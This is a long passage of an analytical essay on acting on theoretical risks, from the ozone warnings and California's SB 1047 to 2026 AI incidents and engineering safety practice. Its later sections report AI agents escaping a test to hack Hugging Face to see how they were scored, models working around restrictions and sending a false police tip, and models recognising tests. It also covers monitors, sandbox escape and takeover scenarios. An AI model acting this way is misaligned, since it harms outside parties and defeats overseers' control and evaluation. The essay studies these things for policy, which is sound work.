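In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Almost nothing destroys CFCs near the ground, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) then attacks ozone (O₃):

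Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Nobody had observed any loss of ozone from CFCs, but scientists could test most steps in the predicted process. They had found CFCs in air far from any factory, and could measure the reactions involved in a laboratory. In 1976 a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone, with a plausible range of 2 to 20%.

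The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden also restricted them. The cost was low, because manufacturers could switch to pumps or other propellants that were often cheaper. If the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer had proved wrong, they could have switched back. The effects of waiting would have been harder to reverse, because CFCs stay in the air for decades.

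By 1984 the estimated eventual ozone loss had fallen to between 2 and 4%, and the theory looked less alarming. Then in 1985 British scientists reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had dropped by about a third. Molina and Rowland had correctly identified the cause, but nobody had predicted its worst effect because the models left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds. These reactions convert chlorine into forms that destroy ozone very quickly when sunlight returns.

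The early limits on spray cans were also incomplete. They reduced the amount of chlorine in the air, but manufacturers kept using CFCs in refrigerators and foams and as solvents, and by the mid-1980s world production was close to its earlier peak. Governments agreed to wider cuts in Montreal in 1987, after the discovery of the ozone hole.

### What these cases can and can't teach

The ozone warning was the only one of the three that led to precautions against a real danger, and it also had the best evidence at the time. It met the knowledge condition with a chain of steps that scientists could check separately. The fear of moon germs had no such chain, and the case against recombinant DNA was in between. Three cases are too few to prove a rule, but they support asking for a testable mechanism before imposing an expensive precaution.

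None of the precautions was very burdensome. The moratorium lasted seven months, and the Apollo quarantine was relaxed whenever it conflicted with the crew's safety or the basic plan of the mission. We can therefore learn little from these cases about whether people would accept a long and burdensome halt. Grace doubts that the biologists at Asilomar would have shut down a whole area of research on a moderate suspicion of danger, since many of them wanted to continue their experiments and avoid legislation. Grace also found little sign that they were preparing for dangers more than 15 years away.

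These five cases are also famous, which makes them a poor sample. People are much more likely to remember a warning that came true or a dramatic meeting of scientists than a warning that everyone ignored and that came to nothing. Suppose scientists issued 200 theoretical warnings, of which ten were right. If historians remember all ten but only ten of the 190 false alarms, half of the remembered warnings will be right, although the true rate is 5%. Someone who collects stories of needless panic can bias the sample in the opposite direction.

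Two collections of precedents can't show how often theoretical warnings are right, because both start from cases where somebody acted. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* calls such cases rare and finds six that somewhat resemble AI development, including Asilomar. AI Impacts has collected cases of early action against a risk, such as the physicist Leó Szilárd's secret patent on the nuclear chain reaction. Grace notes that the main actions at Asilomar largely achieved their immediate aims, but that this may be because Grace chose them for their importance after the fact. A fairer test would start with every theoretical warning in, say, ten years of a scientific journal and find out what happened to each one.

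## The dispute over waiting for an AI disaster

In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage, and to take reasonable steps against any danger they found. Opponents relied heavily on the fact that no AI model had ever caused harm on that scale.

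### Hypothetical risks and a vetoed bill

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who runs an investment fund, complained in KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* that the bill regulated "hypothetical risks" instead of the "concrete risks of actual applications". He expected start-ups to spend money on lawyers and auditors instead of products. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, made a similar objection in a letter to Wiener, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She also made the practical objection that the bill relied on official guidance and standard tests that didn't exist yet. The following week, eight Californian members of Congress urged Governor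 Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, citing its "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why California should lead on AI regulation*.

Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered that he was worried about attacks on power grids and banks, and about models that could help someone make a new pathogen, not about machines exterminating humanity. As evidence, he cited a biologist who expected models to be able to help make such a pathogen soon, and statements by OpenAI and Anthropic that they took the threat seriously. He noted that the largest companies had already promised governments that they would test their models for such dangers. He argued that legislators would never pass anything if they waited for completely clear standards.

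Wiener also told KQED that these were "harms that people are trying to perpetrate today". That is true of attacks on power grids, but people attempted those before chatbots existed. The main disagreement was over how much an AI model would add to an attacker's abilities, and there was little evidence about that in 2024.

Lawmakers had already amended the bill to address some of its critics' objections. One amendment stopped California's attorney general from suing a company for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had occurred, so part of the enforcement would have begun only after the first disaster.

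When Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He objected to using cost to decide which models to regulate, because a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, while a large one would face strict rules even for basic tasks. He wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, which presumably means measuring how its abilities change. He therefore rejected the argument from no prior incident but relied on a version of the practical argument.

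In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Both criticisms can be true, since a cost threshold can include harmless models and miss dangerous ones. But they are reasons to improve the threshold, and Newsom didn't propose another.

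### Probabilities that nobody can check

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to using numerical estimates of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to make such an estimate: counting similar past cases, calculating from a well-tested theory, and using personal judgment. They think human extinction caused by AI has no similar past cases and no theory comparable to the physics of asteroids. That leaves only judgment, which nobody can check against a long record of extinctions.

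They still favour government action, through policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Tokson replied that governments have long acted on risks they could only guess at, including pandemics and climate change. He also criticized one of Narayanan and Kapoor's starting principles, that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. He argued that applying this principle consistently would invalidate a large share of existing law. He recommended maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, and thought it justified bills like SB 1047.

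He supported this with a survey in which, he wrote, a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. In the large survey that AI Impacts ran in 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, depending on how the question was worded, so only the top of that range is a majority. Even 38% is remarkable for people describing their own field, but expertise in building AI doesn't necessarily make someone good at forecasting its effects.

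Tokson also argued that the experts had some basis for their estimates, because each part of an extinction scenario has some precedent. Computers already outperform people at chess and many other tasks. AI systems have pursued goals their designers didn't intend, including one that was supposed to sort data quickly and deleted it instead. Humans have driven many less capable species extinct. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each part and multiply the results.

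This is the method of a probabilistic risk assessment, but with much poorer data. If each of the three probabilities is known only to be between 10% and 90%, their product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%. The precedents show that the scenario isn't absurd, but they don't narrow the range enough for a government to decide how much to spend.

A single probability of extinction would be of limited use to a government, which needs to know how much a particular rule would reduce that probability. Astronomers can work out what an asteroid would do if nobody acted, but AI has no such baseline because companies already try to make their products controllable in order to sell them.

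Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right to distrust the numbers, but governments can still take sensible precautions without them. The Atomic Energy Commission made companies plan for severe reactor accidents even though its experts couldn't agree on how likely such accidents were. Requiring safety tests for the most expensive models might also satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor's condition, because the tests could reveal ordinary security faults even if the risk of extinction is negligible.

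### Radical uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks the future of AI is too uncertain for this kind of argument. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he wrote that nobody had any real idea what changes printing would bring when it began, and that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI either. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He also warned that people who keep debating the distant future tend to become pessimistic, because destruction is much easier to describe than a complicated world that works. He concluded that "we should take the plunge", although he supports research on making AI do what people intend and has funded some of it.

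In the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes the fallacy as arguing that we have no idea what will happen, and therefore it will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or long dead, and someone could list 99 harmless explanations alongside one in which they kill everybody. That wouldn't make the danger 1%, because the explanations may not be equally likely.

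Past cases don't settle the matter either. Someone could count about 100 major inventions since agriculture began, none of which killed everyone, and conclude that the risk is close to zero. Alexander replies with about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent human species wiped out and replaced an earlier one, which would put the risk near 100%. Freitas-Groff (2023) collected such reference classes in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* and believed that nobody had tried this before, largely because superhuman AI has no precedent. Alexander doubts that the exercise helps, since choosing between the classes takes as much argument as estimating the risk directly.

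Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't imply safety, but he goes too far in adding that a totally uncertain statement deserves a probability of 50%. Under that rule, the probability of extinction depends on how the outcomes are listed. It is 50% if the only alternative is survival, but one in three if the alternatives are prosperity and little change. This is the same mistake as counting explanations for the starship. His own estimate of 33% doesn't depend on the rule, since he says he reached it by thinking about AI at length.

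He also passes over Cowen's better argument, that standing still isn't an option. Cowen expected the long period of American dominance and slow technological change to end whatever anyone decided about AI. He thought AI could help with other existential risks, and that China would take the lead if the United States held back. These are reasonable points about the risks of precaution, like Sunstein's about arsenic. But they are also forecasts about a radically new technology. If nobody can predict the effects of AI, Cowen can't be confident in his stated expectation that the good will "considerably outweigh the bad".

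### Evidence that nobody is required to collect

A government that lacks evidence can make companies produce some. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that demanding evidence before passing any regulation can stop people from ever collecting it. AI companies have much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant threatened some users after its release in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Companies also have a reason not to write things down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible fault may later help the other side in court.

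Casper and colleagues base their solution on distinguishing two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with an AI system, while process rules govern how they go about it, for example by making them register large models, assess the risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 process rules that a government could adopt without deciding which AI risks are real.

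They also defend cost thresholds for this purpose, because a threshold that wrongly includes a harmless model only causes its developer some unnecessary paperwork. This answers Newsom well on testing and reporting. But under SB 1047, developers would also have had to act on the test results and could have faced lawsuits over a catastrophe. The argument from missing evidence therefore supports only part of the bill.

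Casper and colleagues compare recent calls for more evidence to those of the tobacco industry in the 1960s, quoting the two side by side to show how similar they sound. The comparison is unfair in one important respect, because by 1965 researchers had statistics on lung cancer in very large numbers of smokers, whereas in 2024 there had been no AI catastrophe to study. Asking for more evidence can therefore be reasonable in the case of AI even if it was an excuse in the case of tobacco.

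The International AI Safety Report, written by about 100 experts with the backing of some 30 governments and published in January 2025, calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in what AI can do may leave them unprepared. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but with much less time between the early and late stages. The report mentions two kinds of policy that might ease the evidence dilemma. A developer can commit in advance to precautions that begin when tests reveal a particular danger, or a government can require evidence of safety before release.

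### Crying wolf

In late 2024 Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. This criticism would be serious if the advocates had predicted that those systems would cause a catastrophe.

The usual examples don't show that past predictions of an AI disaster have failed. OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-2 model in 2019 because it feared misuse such as disinformation, not extinction. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause gave no date for a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, predicted that year that AI smarter than humans would emerge within five to 20 years, so his prediction can't be proved wrong before 2043.

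Some advocates proposed rules for models that turned out to be fairly harmless. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, recommended strict requirements for models trained with at least 10^23 calculations, which it thought could pose an existential risk if they were seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model above that threshold for anyone to download. The proposal was not a prediction of disaster, but people who took it as one had some reason to discount the next warning.

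A warning without a date has a different weakness, because no amount of safe experience can refute it. Four years without a catastrophe are strong evidence only against the prediction that one would happen almost immediately. Advocates who want others to take a longer-term warning seriously should say what they expect to see in the meantime.

### Looking for precedents

Critics also complain that people who fear superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) dismiss every reassuring comparison by saying this technology will be different. If nothing in the past counts, the critics argue, no evidence could change these people's minds. By contrast, the economist James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* lists 13 ways superintelligence could go wrong and looks for historical examples of each.

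One fear is that a small but more capable force could take over a whole society. Miller's examples include Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Inca Empire with a few hundred men by capturing its emperor and exploiting a civil war. Another fear is that an AI with almost any goal would seek power because power helps with nearly everything. Miller points out that revolutionaries with very different ideals have all started by seizing the police and the press, and that a tumour diverts the body's blood supply without any ambitions. Miller also cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges while sending their operators normal readings.

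These examples make the separate fears easier to believe, but they can't show how likely any of them is, because Miller chose cases in which the stronger side won. In a comment under *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, Miller agreed that the essay would have been stronger with some successful defences. The examples are also weak on the most disputed point, whether an AI would do such things when nobody wanted it to. Pizarro set out to conquer, and people built Stuxnet to destroy centrifuges.

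### What changed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. During the test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with each other and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

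Anthropic disclosed in October that during tests and internal use, its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One Claude model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

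There have now been serious AI incidents, although no catastrophe. AI agents hacking a company without permission is no longer "hypothetical", to use Ng's word, but a pandemic designed with the help of AI still is.

Gardels wrote in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that the Hugging Face attack had made a theoretical worry real, and that experts hadn't expected such a thing for decades, if ever. The motive METR described is less dramatic than that suggests, since the agents behaved rather like students who break into an office to see the marking scheme. But an ordinary motive can still lead to a disaster, as at Three Mile Island, where the operators didn't want to damage the core either.

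Whether these incidents count as precursors depends on how much of the path to a disaster they share. In the scenario that Russell and others fear, an AI system pursues something its developers didn't intend, gets past the limits they set, and acts on computers outside their control. It then does enormous harm, or people can't stop it. The Hugging Face attack included everything except the last step, so it is reasonable to call it a precursor. The *Breakthrough Journal* article's comparison of AI incidents to test flights is fair for failures that stay inside the test, but this attack reached another company's computers. Some of Anthropic's cases also arose during internal use, outside any test.

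Turning these precursors into an estimate of risk is much harder. Suppose such incidents happen five times a year. If one in 100 would lead to a catastrophe, the risk is about 5% a year, but if only one in 100,000 would, the risk is about 0.005% a year. Engineers at Thiokol could at least compare the damage to an O-ring with the damage that made one fail. Nobody has a similar measure of how close the agents came to doing something much worse.

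### Small harm and quick correction

A defender of waiting can describe the same events as a success. Nobody is known to have died. The police marked the false tip as spam. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal, published its findings and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. METR investigated the OpenAI agents and reported within weeks. This is what Wildavsky hoped for when he recommended resilience over anticipation. Small incidents revealed a flaw before anything terrible happened, as in the version of the town boiler example most favourable to waiting.

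This is a good argument that people can learn something about AI safety from experience, but a weaker one that they will learn enough in time. The false tip went undetected and unreported for about two months, which the Philadelphia police called unacceptable. If a developer can miss a message to the police for that long, it might also miss something more harmful. The correction also came from the companies that had caused the problem, and their own description of the impact is not an independent estimate.

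Correcting a fault usually requires finding its cause. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, contrast AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the fire to a probable wiring fault and the pure oxygen in the cabin, and then change the design. When an AI model misbehaves, they argue, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning exactly what went wrong inside the model. Cutting off internet access is a more reliable fix because it works whatever the cause, but developers can't use it for products that need the internet.

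The faults may also become harder to see, unlike corrosion in boilers. In ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an Estonian interview, Russell said that agents had so far stolen information as naively as children robbing a bank, but that it was only a matter of time before they learned to hide their tracks. If AI agents get better at hiding what they have done, reported incidents could fall either because developers have fixed the problem or because they have stopped noticing it.

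Russell also describes a deadline that would pass unnoticed. As Gardels reports, he thinks the crucial moment comes when the time left before people lose control of AI is shorter than the time they need to learn how to keep control. After that, even a clear warning would come too late for research alone to solve the problem, and people would also have to slow the technology down. Russell said most people he talks to believe this moment has already passed. That is an opinion, since neither length of time is known, but anyone who defends waiting has to estimate both.

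### Whether a warning disaster will come

In June 2026 Russell told the historian Nils Gilman about an AI company's chief executive, whom he wouldn't name. Gilman writes in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* that this executive expected governments to step in only after a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" and considered that the best outcome available, the alternative being that governments would do nothing until something bigger and irreversible happened. Russell had told NDTV much the same story in February.

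The remark is anonymous and secondhand, so it is poor evidence of what governments will do. But it fits Russell's explanation of why companies continue with a technology that frightens their own leaders. He says a chief executive who stopped alone would lose the investors and be replaced, and competitors would carry on. Gilman reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said they would stop if everyone else did.

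Russell suggested that the disaster might be an engineered pathogen, or a cyberattack that shut down a national power grid or froze a country's financial system for weeks. He estimated that Chernobyl took about 4,000 lives and cost $1 trillion, and that COVID-19 took 20 million lives and cost $16 trillion. People who count on a disaster to change governments' minds can't choose whether it will be on the scale of Chernobyl or of COVID-19.

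Hinton said in November 2026 that AI could cause a large accident within a year, such as a temporary blackout of electricity grids or financial systems, according to Williams (2026) in *By 2027 we could witness a Chernobyl of artificial intelligence*. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* that Hinton regards such an accident as only a matter of time. Hinton said only that the accident could happen within a year, so a year without one wouldn't prove him wrong.

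Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI, doubt that a useful warning will come. They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone wouldn't make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster that people survive would come from a weaker system. People might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies could say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

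Their claim about clumsy attempts assumes that AI will pass quickly from being too weak to do serious damage to being too strong to stop. The 2026 incidents are some evidence against this, because the agents were capable enough to break into a company but not to get away with it. No one knows how long this intermediate stage will last, but it may be short if Russell is right about agents learning to hide their tracks.

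Yudkowsky and Soares's point about wrong lessons has more historical support. They note that many scientists thought COVID-19 might have escaped from a laboratory, yet by August 2025 research that makes viruses more dangerous was still largely unrestricted around the world. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a shock mainly helps people who already have a plan.

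The history of other technologies mostly supports them. A disaster creates pressure to act, but it doesn't ensure that legislators choose the right measure. The sinking of the *Titanic* quickly led to better lifeboat rules, which people had been proposing for decades. But after the *Moselle* exploded, Congress passed an ineffective boiler law and took another 14 years to pass a better one.

Waiting for a warning works only if a smaller disaster comes first and governments then respond correctly in time. Suppose AI is on course for an irreversible catastrophe, the chance of a smaller disaster first is 70%, and the chance that governments would then take the right action in time is 50%. Waiting would prevent the catastrophe only 35% of the time, and even then people would suffer the smaller disaster. These numbers are invented, but anyone who prefers to wait needs to believe the real ones are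 much higher.

Governments can also act without a disaster. Gilman reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 three days after release, because it had shown alarming hacking abilities in tests. Russell told him that the White House had begun talking with AI companies about a system similar to drug approval, which would have been unthinkable six months earlier. So the unnamed executive was at least partly wrong about what it takes for a government to intervene. But the government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later, and in September Russell told NDTV that President Trump believed the whole story about AI risk was a hoax.

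## Applying engineering safety practice to AI

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it had started to use safety cases, a tool that Britain formally introduced for nuclear power in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the most advanced AI models, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some of the engineering tools in building codes and reactor rules require much less knowledge than others, and the ones that require the least are the easiest to use on AI.

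### Making the developer prove safety

A regulator can put the burden of proof on a developer without a theory of how AI fails, because the rule only determines who must show what. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by the company's staff, and another before release. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that researchers who want to run an AI agent must link the job to an approved safety case. OpenAI also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra without anyone having to show that releasing it would cause a disaster. The company's head of safety systems told CBS News, in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the tasks and permissions it had been given.

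However, OpenAI was assessing its own safety case, whereas an applicant for a reactor licence has to convince a separate agency. Even that does not guarantee safety, as the reactor near Detroit showed. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

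Outsiders have begun to check some of the evidence. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators, who will get what ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes as deep access to its models and systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess:

1. Training did not give the model a reason to subvert its developers' controls.
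2. Strong tests do not provoke it to do so.
3. It has not tried to do so during internal use.
4. If it reasoned about subversion, people could detect the reasoning.

Much of the evidence for the second and third claims will be that nobody saw an attempt, and that evidence can't be stronger than the evidence for the fourth. If a model could hide its reasoning, most of the argument would weaken at once.

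Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals limit its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that Buhl and colleagues justified AI safety cases partly by the use of safety cases in other industries. That history is a good reason to adopt the format but a poor reason to believe the conclusion of any particular AI safety case. A reactor's safety case relies on physics tested for decades, while no accepted theory predicts from an AI model's design when it will disobey.

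### Limits and margins without a scale

A government could also try to set a numerical limit on AI risk, as the NRC did for people living near reactors. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the largest AI developers, specifies one part of such a limit, the size of the harm. It requires them to report on their assessments of risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). This threshold doesn't include a probability, so a developer that calculated a one in 1,000 yearly chance of such a harm couldn't tell from it whether that chance was acceptable.

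The NRC's limit on prompt deaths, about one in two million a year for each neighbour of a plant, would be too loose for AI. If AI had that same chance each year of killing everyone on Earth, each person's risk would just meet the limit, but the expected toll would be about 4,000 deaths a year. A sensible limit for AI would have to become stricter as the number of possible deaths rose, as Farmer proposed for reactors. Somebody would then have to show that a developer had met the limit, and a few years without a catastrophe wouldn't be enough evidence.

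Safety margins are also hard to apply to AI. A bridge designer can add a margin because load and strength are both measured as forces. AI developers can count the calculations used to train a model, but nobody has a common unit for the model's ability to get around its safeguards and the safeguards' ability to stop it.

The nearest substitute is a gap between a warning level and a stopping level. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes this for a hypothetical government project to build AI that matches people at all mental tasks. Staff would have to report a dangerous ability well before it reached the level at which work must pause. The gap helps only if tests are frequent enough. In 2025, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time effective computing power doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind's each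 time it grew sixfold. If a model reaches the stopping level with twice the computing power at which it reached the warning level, a developer that tests after each fourfold increase could pass both levels between tests.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for tests that understate what a model can do and for improvements made after testing. Those are the right things to allow for, but the code lets each developer choose the size of the margin, and without a common scale it is hard to see how anyone could check that choice.

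### A risk assessment for one accident

Defence in depth transfers more easily, since a developer can add a second barrier without knowing exactly how likely the first is to fail. OpenAI describes four layers of protection. During training it depends mainly on monitoring and on sandboxes, closed computer environments that limit what a model can reach. After release it depends more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. One safeguard, called Control Room, can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and it rejects all requests if it breaks down. Reactor designers use the same fail-safe principle when they hold up control rods with electromagnets, so that a power cut drops the rods into the core.

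But someone has to notice a problem and give the order. In the incidents that came to light in summer 2026, detecting what the agents had done took at least several days, and sometimes months, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. OpenAI is trying to cut the 35 seconds to zero, but noticing sooner would matter much more.

A probabilistic risk assessment can help a developer find weak points like this. Take one possible harm, in which an AI agent on a hacking test gets onto the internet and disables a hospital's computers. The figures are invented:

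| Step | Assumed figure | Could a developer measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tries to leave the test | 1,000 times a year | Partly, from logs, which may miss disguised attempts |
| Sandbox fails | 1 in 100 attempts | Largely, by having other models try to break out |
| Monitoring doesn't stop the agent in time | 1 in 100 escapes | Partly, by staging escapes |
| Agent breaks into an outside organisation | 1 in 10 | Partly, by attacking copies of real networks |
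| Break-in disables a hospital | 1 in 100 | Barely; this is mostly judgment |

If the steps are independent, there are ten escapes a year, of which monitoring fails to stop an average of 0.1. These lead to 0.01 break-ins and 0.0001 disabled hospitals a year, or one disabled hospital every 10,000 years.

The steps probably aren't independent. Transformer reports that Irregular, a firm that tests models for AI developers, mistakenly gave internet access to models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. If one in ten escapes comes from a setup mistake like this, and the same mistake leaves the job off the monitoring system's list, then one of the ten escapes each year goes unwatched. Monitoring fails to stop 1% of the other nine, or 0.09, so the total is 1.09 unstopped escapes a year instead of 0.1.

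The agent's skill is another shared cause. An agent that can break out of a sandbox is probably also good at hiding what it does and at getting into other people's networks. Suppose the other nine escapes involve such agents, which evade monitoring half the time and then succeed in half their attacks. Monitoring now fails to stop 4.5 of the nine escapes, which lead to 2.25 break-ins, and the unwatched escape adds 0.1.

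| Assumption | Unstopped escapes a year | Break-ins a year | Disabled hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps independent | 0.1 | 0.01 | One in 10,000 years |
| Some setup mistakes also disable monitoring | 1.09 | 0.109 | One in about 920 years |
| The other escapes also involve skilled agents | 5.5 | 2.35 | One in about 43 years |

The risk in the last row is 235 times the risk in the first, although the sandbox still holds 99% of the time.

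Developers can check such a calculation quickly against lesser failures. The predicted rate in the first row is one outside break-in per century. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations, and another OpenAI model used credentials it had found to operate a real website. A developer that had published the first row in January would have had to withdraw it by August, without waiting for harm to a hospital.

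The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another. If both are copies of the same model, they may overlook the same things, much as two pumps from one factory can share a defect. A network with no internet connection fails for different reasons, so it adds more protection than a second AI monitor would. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

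These estimates would go out of date faster than a reactor's. A pump works much as it did 20 years ago, so operators can combine decades of failure records. AI developers replace their models within months, and a new model may try to escape more or less often than the old one and may be better at it. A developer can partly address this by repeating the measurements for each new model. If it stages 300 escape attempts and its monitoring stops them all, the rule of three puts the monitor's failure rate below 1%, and that test is practical to repeat. But the developer can't stage an accident that nobody has thought of, and General Electric's staff had the same difficulty in 1953.

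### When a model can recognise a test

The 300 staged escapes are good evidence only if the agent behaves in them as it would in a real escape. In its December 2026 report, the AI Security Institute found that frontier models often recognise that they may be in a test. Structural engineers don't have this problem, because a steel beam breaks at the same load in a laboratory as in a building.

Suppose an agent recognises 90% of the staged escapes and behaves well in all of those, whatever it would do elsewhere. Only about 30 of the 300 results are then evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour rises from 1% to 10%. If it recognises every test, the 300 clean results set no limit, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. The developer also has to estimate what share of tests the agent recognises, which is difficult if the agent doesn't mention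 its suspicions.

But a model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave better in it. OpenAI found that models with a stronger tendency to reason about how they are being assessed followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* from РБК-Україна. Those tests made the models look worse than they were. So clean results are weaker evidence than they seem, though we can't say in general by how much, and bad results are sometimes misleading too.

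Car regulators have faced a similar problem. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and cut their pollution only then, and researchers discovered the higher emissions by measuring cars on the road. OpenAI likewise says that developers should combine fixed tests with observation of real use and with AI agents that search for bad behaviour. Observing real use works well for common faults that do little damage, but if a fault's first appearance would be a catastrophe, observation would detect it too late to prevent the harm.

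### The laws in force

American law now requires some reporting of AI incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* compares the laws of three states, only one of which is already in force. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Measure | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
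| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours, send in quarterly risk summaries |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to California's, plus independent audits |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties began in August 2025; the Act allows fines from August 2026 | Assess and reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents |
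| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed September 2026, voluntary | Internal controls, outside evaluation, oversight by the board |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed by Britain in November 2026 | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks |

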